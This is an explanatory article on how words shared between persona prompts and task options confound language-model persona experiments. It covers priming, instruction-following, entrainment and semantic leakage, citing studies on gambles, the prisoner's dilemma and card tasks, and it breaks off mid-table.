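# Shared Words Between Persona Prompts and Measured Choices in Language Model Experiments

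## Persona experiments and the problem of shared words

A persona experiment tests whether describing a character to a language model changes what the model chooses. A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text, and a chat assistant uses those probabilities to build its replies one word or piece of a word at a time. Researchers start the text with a short description ("You are a cautious person"), follow it with a task, such as a choice between two payments, and record the answer. They then repeat the task with a different description, or with none, and compare the answers.

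The persona prompt is the description of the persona, and the outcome text is the wording of the task, including its options and scoring labels. Researchers write or choose both with the same subject in mind, so the two can easily share words. When they do, a change in the answers could come from the model answering in character or from a shared word shifting the answer on its own.

### How the experiment runs

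In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) built personas from trait adjectives. One persona reads "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate". Others put the same adjectives in a different frame, such as "Adopt the identity of ...". For comparison, the researchers used three neutral openings: an empty one, "You are a helpful assistant" and "Respond to instructions". The task came next, in fixed wording, and required a strict answer format. In a card game, for instance, the model had to reply with only a single number from 0 to 32, which made the replies easy to count.

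A model can give different answers to the same text on different runs. Han and colleagues therefore repeated their baseline measurements across three openings, three temperature settings (temperature controls how random the replies are) and three runs, for a total of 27 answers per question. They collected both behavioral measures, which are the model's choices in tasks such as the card game, and self-reports, which are its ratings of its own character on a questionnaire.

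A persona can be compared with its opposite instead of a neutral prompt. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, included the pair "risk-seeking and bold" and "cautious and risk-averse" in their materials. Opposites give a larger contrast, but if the answers differ, the researcher cannot tell which persona changed them. Another option is a graded scale. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) defines nine levels of each trait by adding qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" to the adjectives, so that a researcher can check whether choices shift step by step as the description gets stronger.

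### One result, three explanations

Suppose the persona is "You are bold and you enjoy a gamble." The model then chooses between two options. "Accept the gamble" has a 50% chance of paying $100 and otherwise pays nothing. "Keep the sure payment" pays $50.

The gamble also pays $50 on average (half of $100), so the arithmetic favors neither option and the choice depends on attitude. This makes the example sensitive to a persona, and equally sensitive to anything else that influences the answer. It is a standard gamble from a set that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* reuses the set and asks the model to name the smallest sum it would take in place of the gamble. Its instructions begin "You will be given a gamble", and its list of trait adjectives includes "bold" and "adventurous and daring" but not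 the word "gamble".

Suppose the model accepts the gamble 40 times in 100 when the prompt begins with "You are a helpful assistant", and 70 times in 100 with the bold persona. At least three things could have caused the increase.

One possible explanation is keyword priming, in which the mere presence of the word "gamble" in the prompt makes an answer containing "gamble" more probable. If so, the meaning of the persona description would hardly matter. Even "You are bold and you never gamble" would raise acceptance, because it contains the word.

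Another possible explanation is instruction-following. Someone who writes "you enjoy a gamble" and then offers a gamble presumably wants the model to accept it, and developers train chat models at length to do what the prompt asks. In this case the model responds to the clause's meaning, so renaming the option "Flip the coin" would change little. But the hint is only about gambles, so it doesn't imply anything about whether to ask for a higher salary.

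Researchers usually hope that a trait effect explains the choice. Under this explanation, the persona describes a disposition, such as boldness, and the disposition leads to the choice. It also leads to choices that the persona never mentions, such as making a higher opening demand in a negotiation or turning over more cards in a card game where the word "gamble" never appears.

All three accounts predict a move from 40 to 70, so that result cannot decide between them. More than one could also be true, with some of the 30 points coming from the repeated word and the rest from the description. Instruction-following and a trait effect are not fully distinct either, because a persona prompt such as "be bold" is itself a kind of instruction. In practice, the difference is that a trait effect extends to tasks the description does not name, which the other two accounts give no reason to expect.

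The word "gamble" is a confound, a factor that changes along with the one under study and can affect the outcome by itself. When experimenters switch the persona from the helpful assistant to the bold gambler, they mean to change only the described disposition, but they also add the word "gamble" to the prompt.

Repeating the test 27 times, or 27,000 times, shrinks only the part of the difference that comes from chance, because the word "gamble" appears in every run with the persona. Random assignment, the usual protection in experiments on people, does not help either. It evens out differences between the participants who receive a treatment, but this confound is part of the treatment. An opposite persona can make the problem worse. "You are cautious and you prefer a sure payment" removes "gamble" but adds "sure payment", the wording of the other option, so for both personas the shared words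 now favor the choice that the described character is supposed to produce.

In the simplest case, a persona prompt and an option contain the same word. A persona can also be close in meaning to an option without sharing a word, as "daring" is to "gamble".

### Probability and log-odds

Many of the experiments report their effects in log-odds, a rescaled form of probability. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

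log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

In the example, acceptance at 40% gives odds of 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.667 and log-odds of −0.405. Log-odds are zero at a probability of 50% and negative when the event is less likely than not. Acceptance at 70% gives odds of 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.333 and log-odds of 0.847. The persona raises the log-odds by 1.25, which multiplies the odds by 3.5.

The log-odds scale is useful because the same change in log-odds produces a smaller change in percentage points near 0% or 100%. If a second model already accepts the gamble 90% of the time, its odds are 9. Multiplying them by 3.5 gives 31.5, which is a probability of about 97%. The persona shifts both models' log-odds equally, even though it raises the first model's probability by 30 percentage points and the second's by only 7. The scale also matches how language models work. A model computes a raw score for every possible next word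 before it produces probabilities, and the log-odds between two one-word answers are the difference between their scores.

Researchers with access to those probabilities do not need to count replies. Kocielnik and colleagues calculate the log-odds from the probability the model assigns to each permitted answer, so random variation in sampled replies does not affect the result.

### Four tasks and two questionnaires

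The money choice above is the simplest possible task. Four others come up often in this field, two about dealing with other people and two about risk.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. A common set of payoffs gives each player 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other player gets none. Defecting always earns a player more points, whatever the other player does, but both players score lower when both defect than when both cooperate. The usual name for one of the options, "cooperate", shares its stem with "cooperative", a common trait adjective.

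In the dictator game, one player receives a sum, perhaps $10, and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. Researchers use the amount given as a measure of generosity.

The Columbia Card Task measures risk-taking. In *Jokers in the deck*, Kapadia, Tang and John (2026) describe a player who faces 32 cards in four rows of eight and knows from the start the value of a gain card, the penalty for a loss card and the number of loss cards. Each gain card adds to the player's total, and the first loss card ends the round and subtracts the penalty. *A Censored Mixture Model for Modeling Risk Taking* gives an example in which each gain card adds 30 points and the single loss card subtracts 750. A player who turns ten gain cards and then hits the loss card finishes with 10 × 30 − 750 = −450 points. A player who plans to turn 16 cards has a 50% chance of hitting a loss card if the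 deck contains one, and about an 89% chance if it contains three.

The task has a "hot" version, in which the player turns cards one at a time and sees each result, and a "cold" version, in which the player says in advance how many cards to turn. The cold version suits language models because it needs only one answer. Kocielnik and colleagues use it and measure the log-odds that the model chooses 17 or more cards, which is more than half the deck.

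In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, the player pumps up a virtual balloon. Each pump adds a little money to a temporary bank, and the player can stop and collect at any time. If the balloon bursts, which happens at a point the player doesn't know, the player loses the money for that balloon. For people, the score is the average number of pumps on balloons that did not burst. For language models, Kocielnik and colleagues again ask for a number in advance and calculate the log-odds that the model chooses more than half the permitted maximum. Players are told the risks in the card game but not in the balloon task, so a persona effect that appears in both is less likely to depend on one format.

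The two questionnaires collect self-reports. The Big Five Inventory, or BFI, measures the five broad dimensions that many psychologists use to describe personality:

- openness (curiosity and a taste for new ideas)
- conscientiousness (order, reliability, self-discipline)
- extraversion (sociability, energy, assertiveness)
- agreeableness (kindness, trust, willingness to cooperate)
- neuroticism (a tendency to worry and low mood)

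The common 44-item version, the BFI-44, consists of short self-descriptions that the respondent rates from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). None mentions risk. Kocielnik and colleagues calculate a risk score by adding the scores for openness and extraversion and subtracting those for the other three traits, following a profile of risk-takers from research on people.

The Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale (DOSPERT) is directly about risk. Respondents rate how likely they would be to engage in each of 30 risky activities, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely). The activities cover ethics, health and safety, recreation, social life, gambling and investment. Some of the gambling items resemble the card and balloon tasks in content, so DOSPERT is closer than the other questionnaire to the behavior it might predict. Those items also make its wording closer to that of a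 persona about a gambler.

### Predicting conduct in a new task

People care whether a language model takes an imaginary $50 mainly because they would like to use the answer to forecast its behavior. Kocielnik and colleagues describe two ways practitioners rely on dispositions. One is to ask a model how it would act and treat the reply as a prediction, which takes fewer resources than a full behavioral test. The other is to write a single specification such as "be risk-averse" and reuse it, which is easier to write and audit than a separate policy for every task. Both assume that the same disposition underlies the model's answers and its actions.

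Suppose a company wants an agent, a model that takes actions on its behalf, to be careful when buying supplies. It writes the persona "You are cautious and you prefer a sure payment", tests it on the $50 choice, and finds that the agent turns down the gamble nine times in ten. In its real work, the agent instead has to decide whether to pay a new supplier before the goods arrive, and its options are "Make the payment now" and "Wait for delivery".

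If the test measured a trait effect, the company has some reason to expect the agent to wait. If the agent was following an instruction, that prediction is weaker, because a preference for sure payments does not clearly determine what to do about an unknown supplier. Keyword priming is the worst case, because the word the persona shares with the new options, "payment", appears in the riskier one. The persona could then make the agent more likely to choose the behavior the company wrote it to prevent, and the earlier test would not have revealed this risk.

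The distinction matters less when the new task repeats the old one. An agent that only chooses between options labelled "gamble" and "sure payment" may behave as predicted whichever account is true. A better test of the bold persona is a task that uses none of the persona's telling words. The card-game prompt by Han and colleagues comes close. It describes cards, points and how many cards to turn over, and does not contain "bold", "enjoy" or "gamble".

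## Kinds of overlap between a persona and a choice

Removing the word "gamble" from a persona may leave other links to the task. The persona may still contain a synonym, describe someone who gambles, or set a goal that only the gamble can meet. These links can affect the model's answer in different ways, so a researcher needs to know which are present before interpreting a result.

Three sets of published prompts cover most of the kinds of overlap. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2024) wrote role prompts for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and had it play the prisoner's dilemma and the dictator game. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) gave models one-line preferences, political labels and beliefs, then had them make economic choices. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and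 colleagues (2026) wrote short biographies of 20 Portuguese characters for a prisoner's dilemma in which the moves are SPLIT (cooperate) and STEAL (defect).

| Case | Definition | Persona | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same word | The persona and an option contain the same word or the same stem | "You enjoy a gamble" (invented) | "Accept the gamble" or "Keep the sure payment" |
| Near-synonym | A word in the persona means roughly the same as a word in an option, with no shared stem | A "car owner" (Horton and colleagues) | Raise, keep or cut "the auto program" |
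| Described conduct | The persona already behaves in the way the task measures | A fisherman who shares his catch and gives more than he receives (Leon and colleagues) | SPLIT or STEAL |
| Stated goal | The persona has an aim that, combined with the payoffs, ranks one option above the rest | "You only care about your own payoff" (Horton and colleagues) | "Left" or "Right", each a division of money |
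| Broad profile | The persona has general traits and no word, conduct or goal tied to the task's subject | A philosophy student who is rational, detached and thinks before acting (Leon and colleagues) | SPLIT or STEAL |

"Same word" and "near-synonym" describe vocabulary, while the other three cases describe content, so one persona can fit two cases. For example, "You enjoy a gamble" shares a word with the option and also describes the measured conduct. The classification also depends on both the persona and the task. If the fisherman plays a card game, his habit of sharing fish has nothing to do with the number of cards he turns over.

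### Which option contains the shared word

A shared word can appear in an option that the persona should not prefer. Horton and colleagues reran a budget problem in which a safety commission divides money between research on cars and research on highways. They gave each simulated person one of twelve beliefs about the importance of car and highway safety, and created a car owner and a non-owner for each belief, for a total of 24 agents. One option would "decrease the highway program" and raise the auto program by the same amount.

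Someone who believes in highway safety should reject that option, even though it contains the word "highway". Keyword priming would make the model more likely to choose it, against the meaning of the belief. The published results cannot show which influence is stronger, because the researchers were studying a preference for whichever budget the prompt presents as the current one, and their statistical model does not separate the agents by belief.

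Overlap matters when the persona is closer to one option than to its rival, and some shared words favor neither. Phelps and Russell introduce their prisoner's dilemma as "a study of investment choices", and one of their early personas is an "ethical investor". The two phrases share a stem, but both moves are investments, so the repetition doesn't obviously favor either one.

### When the model never sees the shared word

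One of Phelps and Russell's cooperative personas, numbered C0, is a "helpful and cooperative individual" who values teamwork. They score each game by how often the model cooperates. This seems to be a clear case of the same word appearing in the persona and the outcome.

The prompt, however, labels the moves Green and Blue, One and Two, or 1 and 2. The word "cooperate" is a placeholder in the researchers' code, and the program replaces it before the prompt reaches the model. The program also swaps the two labels at random, so Green sometimes means cooperation and sometimes defection. The overlap is therefore between the persona and the researchers' name for the result, and repeating the stem "cooperat-" cannot directly make "Green" more likely than "Blue".

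The model could still introduce the word "cooperate" itself. In some runs the prompt asked it to explain each choice, and if it wrote "I want to cooperate", the word would be in the text before the next round. The model may also recognize the game. Phelps and Russell list GPT-3.5's exposure to the large literature on the prisoner's dilemma as a possible limitation of their work.

C0 has a more serious link to the outcome than the adjective "cooperative". The same sentence adds that this person "always seeks the best outcome for all parties involved". In the example prompt, both players earn $5 if both cooperate and $3 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $7 and the other gets nothing. When the partner cooperates, the pair earns $10 in total if the model cooperates and $7 if it defects. When the partner defects, the totals are $7 and $6. If "best outcome for all parties" means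 the largest total, cooperating produces it whatever the partner does. On that reading, C0 states a goal that favors cooperation, and deleting "cooperative" would leave that goal in place.

Another persona in the group, C2, is a community organizer. The job title shares no stem with "cooperate", yet most readers would expect an organizer to work well with others. A comparison of C0 and C2 would be a reasonable first check on whether the adjective matters, but the published averages combine all three cooperative prompts:

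| Persona group | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperative moves | Dictator game: share of the money given |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% | 44% |
| Cooperative | 62% | 38% |
| Control | 56% | 18% |
| Selfish | 41% | 5% |
| Competitive | 34% | 3% |

These numbers are dated, since they come from three versions of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released between March and November 2023. They are still useful because the options were named with colors and numbers in random order, which makes repetition of an option's name a poor explanation for the gap between 62% and 34%. Instruction-following is still a good explanation, because the task text told the model to make decisions "consistent with the role outlined earlier", which turns every persona into something close to an order.

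The dictator game prompt also stated a goal, "The object is to earn money for yourself", which matched the selfish and competitive personas but conflicted with the cooperative and altruistic ones. Some of the low giving in the bottom two rows may come from that sentence and not from the personas.

Phelps and Russell give results for each prompt in an earlier set of runs. The competitive personas were a ruthless equities trader, an athlete who wants to win at any cost and an ambitious entrepreneur. Under each of the three, the model cooperated in at most 1% of moves against partners that opened by cooperating, and in 26% to 31% against partners that opened by defecting. The descriptions use quite different words but produced nearly the same play, which counts against any explanation that rests on a particular word. A shared goal could still explain the result, because all three descriptions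 are about putting oneself ahead of others.

### A complete instruction with no shared words

A persona can almost fully determine a choice while sharing almost no words with the options. Horton and colleagues used games in which the model, as Person B, picks one of two divisions of money. In their example, "Left" gives Person A 400 and Person B 600, and "Right" gives them 700 and 300. The self-interested persona is the sentence "You only care about your own payoff". None of its words appears in either option, but anyone who takes it literally must choose "Left", because it gives Person B 600 instead of 300.

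Two other personas work the same way. One cares only about fairness between the players, which also favors "Left", where their payoffs differ by 200 instead of 400. The other cares only about the players' total payoff, which favors neither option in this game because both divisions add up to 1,000. The same goal can determine the choice in one game but not in another, so checking for this overlap requires applying the goal to the payoffs, not just comparing wording.

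In the February 2026 revision of the paper, the researchers ran each game 100 times with each persona on four models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek. Without a persona, Llama-3-70B leaned towards selfish choices and the other three towards the larger total. With a persona, all four followed the stated preference almost perfectly. The exceptions included a game the paper calls spiteful, in which DeepSeek and Llama-3-70B did not take the option the fairness persona required.

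Horton and colleagues rightly present this as evidence that models follow instructions well. This kind of persona is more an experimental control than a character. It shows that the model can find the selfish option when asked, which a researcher needs to know before drawing conclusions from a failure to find it.

The same personas also helped predict human play in new games, which complicates the test for a trait effect. For each model, the researchers found the mixture of the three personas that best matched human choices in the simple games. For GPT-4o, it was 53% self-interested, 37% concerned with the total and 10% concerned with fairness. They then used each model's mixture to predict human play in two-stage games, where Person A first decides whether to let Person B choose. Across the four models, the mean squared error was 0.094, compared with 0.182 for models without personas.

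So a stated goal can affect choices beyond the task it was written for. But the new games still had payoffs, which the goal is about. A trait effect would have to extend to choices that don't include the quantity the persona is supposed to care about.

### Describing the conduct to be measured

Francisco Moreira, a character in the Split or Steal experiment, is a retired fisherman of 50. His biography, which the model receives in Portuguese, describes a man who spent his life sharing fish with his neighbors, and who gives more than he receives and doesn't mind. In the game, he must choose whether to split or steal. If he splits and the other player steals, he gets 0 points and the other player gets 5. The biography already describes him as willing to give more than he receives, so it implies that he will split before the game begins.

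The Francisco persona is in Portuguese and his moves are in English, so a program that counts matching words would find no overlap. But the verb in "dividir o peixe" (to share out the fish) is also an ordinary Portuguese word for "split", so a bilingual reader would see a near-synonym.

Leon and colleagues removed some of the vocabulary by telling the models never to use "cooperate", "payoff" or "strategy" in conversation. They also told the models to decide "based on who you are, not what seems fair", which makes it harder to tell whether a trait affected the choice or the model was following instructions.

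It is hard to say how much Francisco's description added to cooperation. The researchers ran 160 sessions of 15 rounds on four small open models, against an opponent run by GPT-4.1 mini. Both players split in roughly 74% of the 2,400 rounds. Two of the models, phi4 and Ministral 3, split throughout most sessions, so even a very generous persona could raise their cooperation only slightly. Francisco's group of trusting and altruistic characters was among the most consistently cooperative, as was a group defined by duty and reliability.

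Rita Azevedo, the philosophy student in the table, is a better example of a broad profile. Nothing in her biography concerns money, sharing or trust. She belongs to the group that Leon and colleagues call Analytical, which had the lowest share of mutual splits and the strongest tendency to steal from a partner who split. This could reflect a trait, since a detached player might weigh the points unemotionally. But the group's only other member is a student who likes betting and would rather risk a lot to win a lot. His biography comes much closer to describing the measured behavior, and the group average does not separate his choices from hers.

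### Denied traits and borrowed words

The persona "You are not a gambler" and the option "Accept the gamble" are a same-word case because "gambler" and "gamble" share a stem, but the persona describes the measured conduct only to deny it. Keyword priming would still raise acceptance, as with the bold persona that never gambles, while instruction-following and a trait effect would both lower it. Experiments can therefore use negation to distinguish priming from the other two.

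A denial can be as specific as a direct description. Miguel Lopes, a history student in the Split or Steal game, refuses to take advantage of anyone, even at his own expense. The game has only two moves, so refusing to steal amounts to splitting. In the Columbia Card Task, "not a gambler" would rule out the highest numbers and leave the model to choose among the rest.

The shared word can also describe someone else's behavior. Mariana Santos, a law student in the same game, has found it hard to trust people since a colleague stole the credit for group work from her. Her Portuguese biography contains the past tense of a verb for "steal", but she is the victim, so the word is not evidence of what she would do herself. Her distrust is also a good reason to steal first, so priming and character both favor stealing, and researchers cannot use this persona to separate their effects.

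### Occupations and labels that imply a view

A job title can imply a trait without naming it. One way to classify such a persona is to consider the title alone. "You are an equities trader" is a broad profile for the prisoner's dilemma, although the job has a reputation. Phelps and Russell's full version also states a goal by describing the trader as ruthless and adding that the trader "prioritizes personal gain".

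This treatment is hard to apply to some titles because the job consists of the measured conduct. A philanthropist is by definition someone who gives money away, so the title describes the conduct measured in the dictator game. The link is looser in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating can also earn the player more money over several rounds.

Political labels raise the same difficulty. Horton and colleagues gave GPT-4 one of six labels, such as "You are a socialist" or "You are a libertarian", and asked whether a store acts fairly when it raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $16, $20, $40 or $100 after a storm. Although none of the labels mentions prices or shops, the socialist and leftist agents called the increases unfair or very unfair, and the conservative and libertarian agents were more accepting. In about half of the 24 combinations of label and price, all 100 answers were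 identical.

The wording of "You are a socialist" places it with the broad profiles, but a great deal of text links socialism to opinions about prices. Horton and colleagues worried that the model might be repeating that text, so they translated the task into ten languages, replaced the shovels with other goods, and asked GPT-4 to invent versions that would make the agents answer differently. Left-leaning agents did not rate the increases as fairer than right-leaning agents did in any of these versions.

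Those checks make it unlikely that the result depends on the snow-shovel story, but they keep the label and whatever opinions about markets the model associates with it. A persona without any task vocabulary is not automatically a clean test of disposition, because a label associated with a well-known position on the question nearly supplies the answer.

### Words with two senses

A persona and a choice can share a word that means something different in each. If a persona "wants to do what is right" and the options are "Left" and "Right", a word count finds an overlap even though the first "right" is moral and the second is a direction. Phelps and Russell use "bank" to explain how a model can handle this. The surrounding words show that "bank" means a financial institution in a sentence about robbery and a mound of earth in Darwin's sentence about an "entangled bank". The model builds its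 representation of a word from its context, so the two uses need not have the same effect on what follows.

The early prompts contain a less obvious overlap. The cooperative move was "project green", and one of the altruistic personas was a devoted environmentalist. "Green" was only a color label, but it is also the everyday word for environmental causes. The ethical investor persona, committed to "sustainable and socially responsible practices", has the same connection to the word.

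The results give some evidence that the word "green" raised cooperation for the ethical investor, but no clear evidence that it did for the environmentalist. Against partners that opened by defecting, the model cooperated in 94% of moves as the investor, compared with about 50% as a manager or a scientist, the other two personas with mixed motives. Against partners that opened by cooperating, the investor's rate was about 50%, compared with 30% to 37% for the other two. As the environmentalist, the model cooperated in 82% to 97% of moves depending on the partner, but it also cooperated in 91% to 93% as a philanthropist, a persona with no link to the color. The investor might also cooperate more because of its ethical commitments rather than the word "green". The later experiment addresses this problem by randomly swapping the labels, so that an attraction to the word would raise defection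 about as often as cooperation.

Translation can change the meaning of the persona instead of the option. When Horton and colleagues ran the snow-shovel question in other languages, the "liberal" agents rated price increases as fairer than the moderates did, which put them to the right of center. The researchers suggest that the word may mean something different outside English-speaking countries. In much of Europe, "liberal" describes someone who favors free markets.

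## How words in a prompt change the probability of an answer

Keyword priming can explain the bold persona's result only if a word in a prompt can make an answer more likely without giving the model a reason to choose it. Researchers have documented two effects of this kind. In contextual entrainment, a word that has appeared becomes more likely to appear again. In semantic leakage, a word makes answers associated with it more likely, even if the word itself never recurs.

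### Contextual entrainment

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, measured how much likelier a token (a word or piece of a word) becomes once the model has seen it. They turned simple facts into questions for the model to complete, such as "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are". They then put one of four kinds of text in front:

- a related fact ("On the inside, bananas are white.")
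- an unrelated fact ("The capital of Canada is Ottawa.")
- a false statement ("On the inside, bananas are green.")
- a single random word ("Promotion")

None of the added tokens ("white", "Ottawa", "green" and "Promotion") answers the question. The researchers compared each token's raw score, or logit, with and without the extra text in five models: GPT-2 XL, two Llama 2 models, and the base and chat-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

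The scores rose in all five models, even for random words unrelated to the question. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the average probability of the random word rose roughly tenfold, from about 0.03% to 0.35%. In the chat-tuned version, it rose about a hundredfold, to a similar level. Meaning still affected the size of the increase, and false statements had a stronger effect than true ones.

A tiny probability is still small after a tenfold increase. The base model's average probability for the correct answer fell only from 38% to 34%, so "Promotion" remained an unlikely answer. A small shift in probability is more likely to change the answer when two options are nearly equal, like the gamble and the sure payment.

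### The change in log-probability

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, write the effect as a difference between two log-probabilities:

Δ log π(w | c, q) = log π(w | c, q) − log π(w | q)

Here q is the question, c is the text placed before it, w is a word that appears in c, and π is the probability that the model's next token is w. A positive result means the added text made w more likely.

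In base Llama 3.1 8B, the random word has an average probability of 0.00353 when it is in the prompt and 0.000341 when it is not. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −5.6 and −8.0, and their difference of about 2.3 corresponds to the tenfold increase.

The formula describes the change in one word's probability, but a choice also depends on the other option. Suppose the model in the gamble example can answer only "gamble" or "payment", and the persona raises the probability of "gamble" from 40% to 70%. The log-probability of "gamble" rises by ln(0.7) − ln(0.4) = 0.56, and that of "payment" falls by ln(0.6) − ln(0.3) = 0.69. The rise and the fall add up to the 1.25 shift in log-odds calculated earlier.

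### The attention heads involved

Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to the point where it is computing the next one. Niu and colleagues searched the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B for a small set they could switch off to suppress entrainment, and found 36 for questions about capital cities. When the prompt contained a misleading city, that city ranked about 38th on average among all possible next tokens. Switching off the 36 heads lowered it to about 1,290th, much closer to its rank of 1,757th without the misleading text. The correct city stayed first throughout.

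The researchers found different sets of 30 to 110 heads for other kinds of fact. It is less clear exactly which heads matter. Five repeat searches on capital cities returned between 60 and 96 heads, and any two searches shared only 32% to 55% of the heads found by either.

Liu and Chu found a set of attention heads that affects entrainment across more kinds of task. For each of six models, they ran separate searches for 16 kinds of fact and kept the heads that appeared in at least half of the searches, or 2% to 4% of the model's heads. Switching these off cut entrainment roughly in half, while switching off the same number of random heads did almost nothing. This qualifies the earlier conclusion by Niu and colleagues that the heads are specific to each task.

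### Whole sentences and larger models

Liu and Chu also extended the measurement from single tokens to whole sentences, using 26 open models from seven families. They put a sentence such as "Paris is part of France." before the question "Which country is Tokyo in?" and measured how much more likely the model became to repeat that sentence as its answer. Across the six models in the head search, the log-probability rose by an average of 2.02 per token, which multiplies each token's probability by about 7.5.

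The added text also changed the answers that models wrote. When the text contained a false claim about the subject of the question ("Tokyo is part of France."), base Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 79% to 22%, and the chat-tuned version's fell from 79% to 55%. Some of that drop may come from the models treating the claim as true, so it does not measure the effect of repetition alone.

In a second test, closer to a persona experiment, the researchers gave models a first-person opinion on one topic, such as wanting neighbors who share the speaker's language and customs, and then asked about another, such as the importance of family. They classified each answer as closer to a supporting or an opposing statement. When a model's usual answer was supportive, it stayed supportive 82% of the time after a supportive opinion on the other topic and 73% after an opposing one. Some answers changed even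 when the added text was the model's own usual answer, so the opinion's direction doesn't explain every change. But the gap between 82% and 73% suggests that a stated view can influence answers on other topics.

Some of these effects shrink in larger models, while others grow. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested the Cerebras-GPT family from 111 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). As the models grew, the logit increase from a false statement fell from 9.69 to 2.30, but the increase from a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. In newer families, Liu and Chu found that larger models were generally less likely to repeat a whole sentence from the prompt but gave a bigger boost to other sentences on similar topics. If this also holds for personas, removing exact repetitions may help less in larger models.

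### Semantic leakage

*Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o completed "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver", and "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" with "eucalyptus leaves". The completions are closely associated with "yellow" and "koalas", though they don't repeat those words.

A word in a prompt can affect the answer through a meaning that the prompt does not use. When GPT-4 completed a story about a woman who "got cold feet" before speaking, it gave her an injured ankle. Ambiguous words in personas, such as "right" or "green", may affect answers in the same way.

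The researchers measure how often this happens with a leak rate, calculated in four steps:

1. Run a control prompt, such as "He works as a", and record the answer.
2. Add the unrelated concept ("He likes yellow.") and record the new answer.
3. Use software to score how similar each answer is in meaning to the concept, "yellow".
4. Score the pair 1 if the new answer is more similar to the concept, 0 if the control answer is, and 0.5 for a tie.

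The leak rate is the average score over all pairs, as a percentage. Suppose the control answer is "teacher", with a similarity to "yellow" of 0.18, and the other answer is "school bus driver", with a similarity of 0.31 (both numbers are invented). The pair scores 1, as it would if the second similarity were 0.9, so the rate measures how often answers move towards the concept but not how far.

With no leakage, the expected rate is 50%, because random differences between the answers should favor each side equally. The rate would be 75% if half the answers always moved towards the concept and the other half split evenly (50% + 25%), so a rate of 75% does not mean that three-quarters of the answers leaked.

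Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 prompts and tested 13 models, using three different programs to score similarity. Averaging their results by type of model gives:

| Models | BERTScore | SentenceBERT | OpenAI embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and 3, base | 70% | 65% | 75% |
| Llama 2 and 3, chat-tuned | 75% | 69% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o | 74% | 67% | 85% |

These are old models, but the difference between the base and chat-tuned versions matters because persona experiments usually use chat models. The researchers suggest that tuning may reward answers that seem more specific and informative, and that leaking answers often seem that way. The measured leak rate also depends heavily on the scoring program, especially for the GPT models. Two people judged the answers of the largest chat-tuned Llama 3 model and found a leak rate of 67%, somewhat below the automatic scores of 71%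 to 77%.

### Smaller models and later tests

Smaller models might leak less because they have learned fewer associations. Smilga (2025), in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, tested this with four chat-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. On the original 109 prompts, the BERTScore leak rates were 69%, 75%, 83% and 75%, from smallest to largest. The smallest model often wrote the same continuation whatever color the prompt mentioned, so its lower rate partly reflects a failure to use the context.

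The peak at 3 billion parameters has a different cause. That model tended to repeat the prompt's own words, as in "The cake was topped with tangerine orange icing. The candles were colored... tangerine orange". These repetitions count toward the leak rate because a word is very similar to itself. A high score can come from this repetition, called entrainment, as well as from association, and researchers have to read the answers to tell which.

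*Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (Köprü, Mashal and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite trend in base Llama models. On its hand-written prompts, the leak rate fell from 83% at 1 billion parameters to 69% at 8 billion. The two studies used different prompts and model families, so the effect of model size remains unsettled.

Köprü and colleagues also measured whether the mood of an irrelevant sentence, such as "I lost my keys on the way here", carries over into the answer. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant information did not reliably help. For the chat-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the rate of carryover fell from 65% to 60% on one set of prompts but rose from 66% to 70% on another. Telling a model to disregard a persona's wording may also be unreliable.

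### Concepts that belong to someone else

A concept in a prompt can leak into the answer even when it describes a different person. The school bus answer could be an inference about the man described, since someone who likes yellow might enjoy driving a yellow bus. Leakage would then be an exaggerated form of what a persona prompt is meant to produce. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested this explanation with prompts such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". Henry's tastes provide no information about Michael's, yet all nine models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, had leak rates above 50%. Four leaked more in this condition than when the prompt described only one person.

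The researchers then used concepts with gender stereotypes and asked for a person's likely gender. For example, the person shops at a cosmetics store in the direct version but only walks past it in the indirect version. Indirect mentions of concepts stereotyped as female raised the share of "female" answers from 14% to 35%. Across all the concepts, the indirect version shifted answers towards the stereotype 73% as much as the direct version did.

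Chen and colleagues also measured the log-odds of female versus male words in four base models. The average shift was 0.81 for the direct version, such as shopping at a cosmetics store, and 0.66 for the indirect version, such as walking past one. Shopping there is at least some evidence about a person's gender, but walking past is almost none. Most of the shift therefore does not require the model to connect the concept with the person, so a persona experiment could produce a similar shift without the model representing a character.

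### Predictions for the gamble

When the wording changes, entrainment and leakage would affect the probability of choosing the risky option differently. The table gives the predictions for both and for a trait effect.

| Text before the task | Risky option | Entrainment | Leakage | Trait effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
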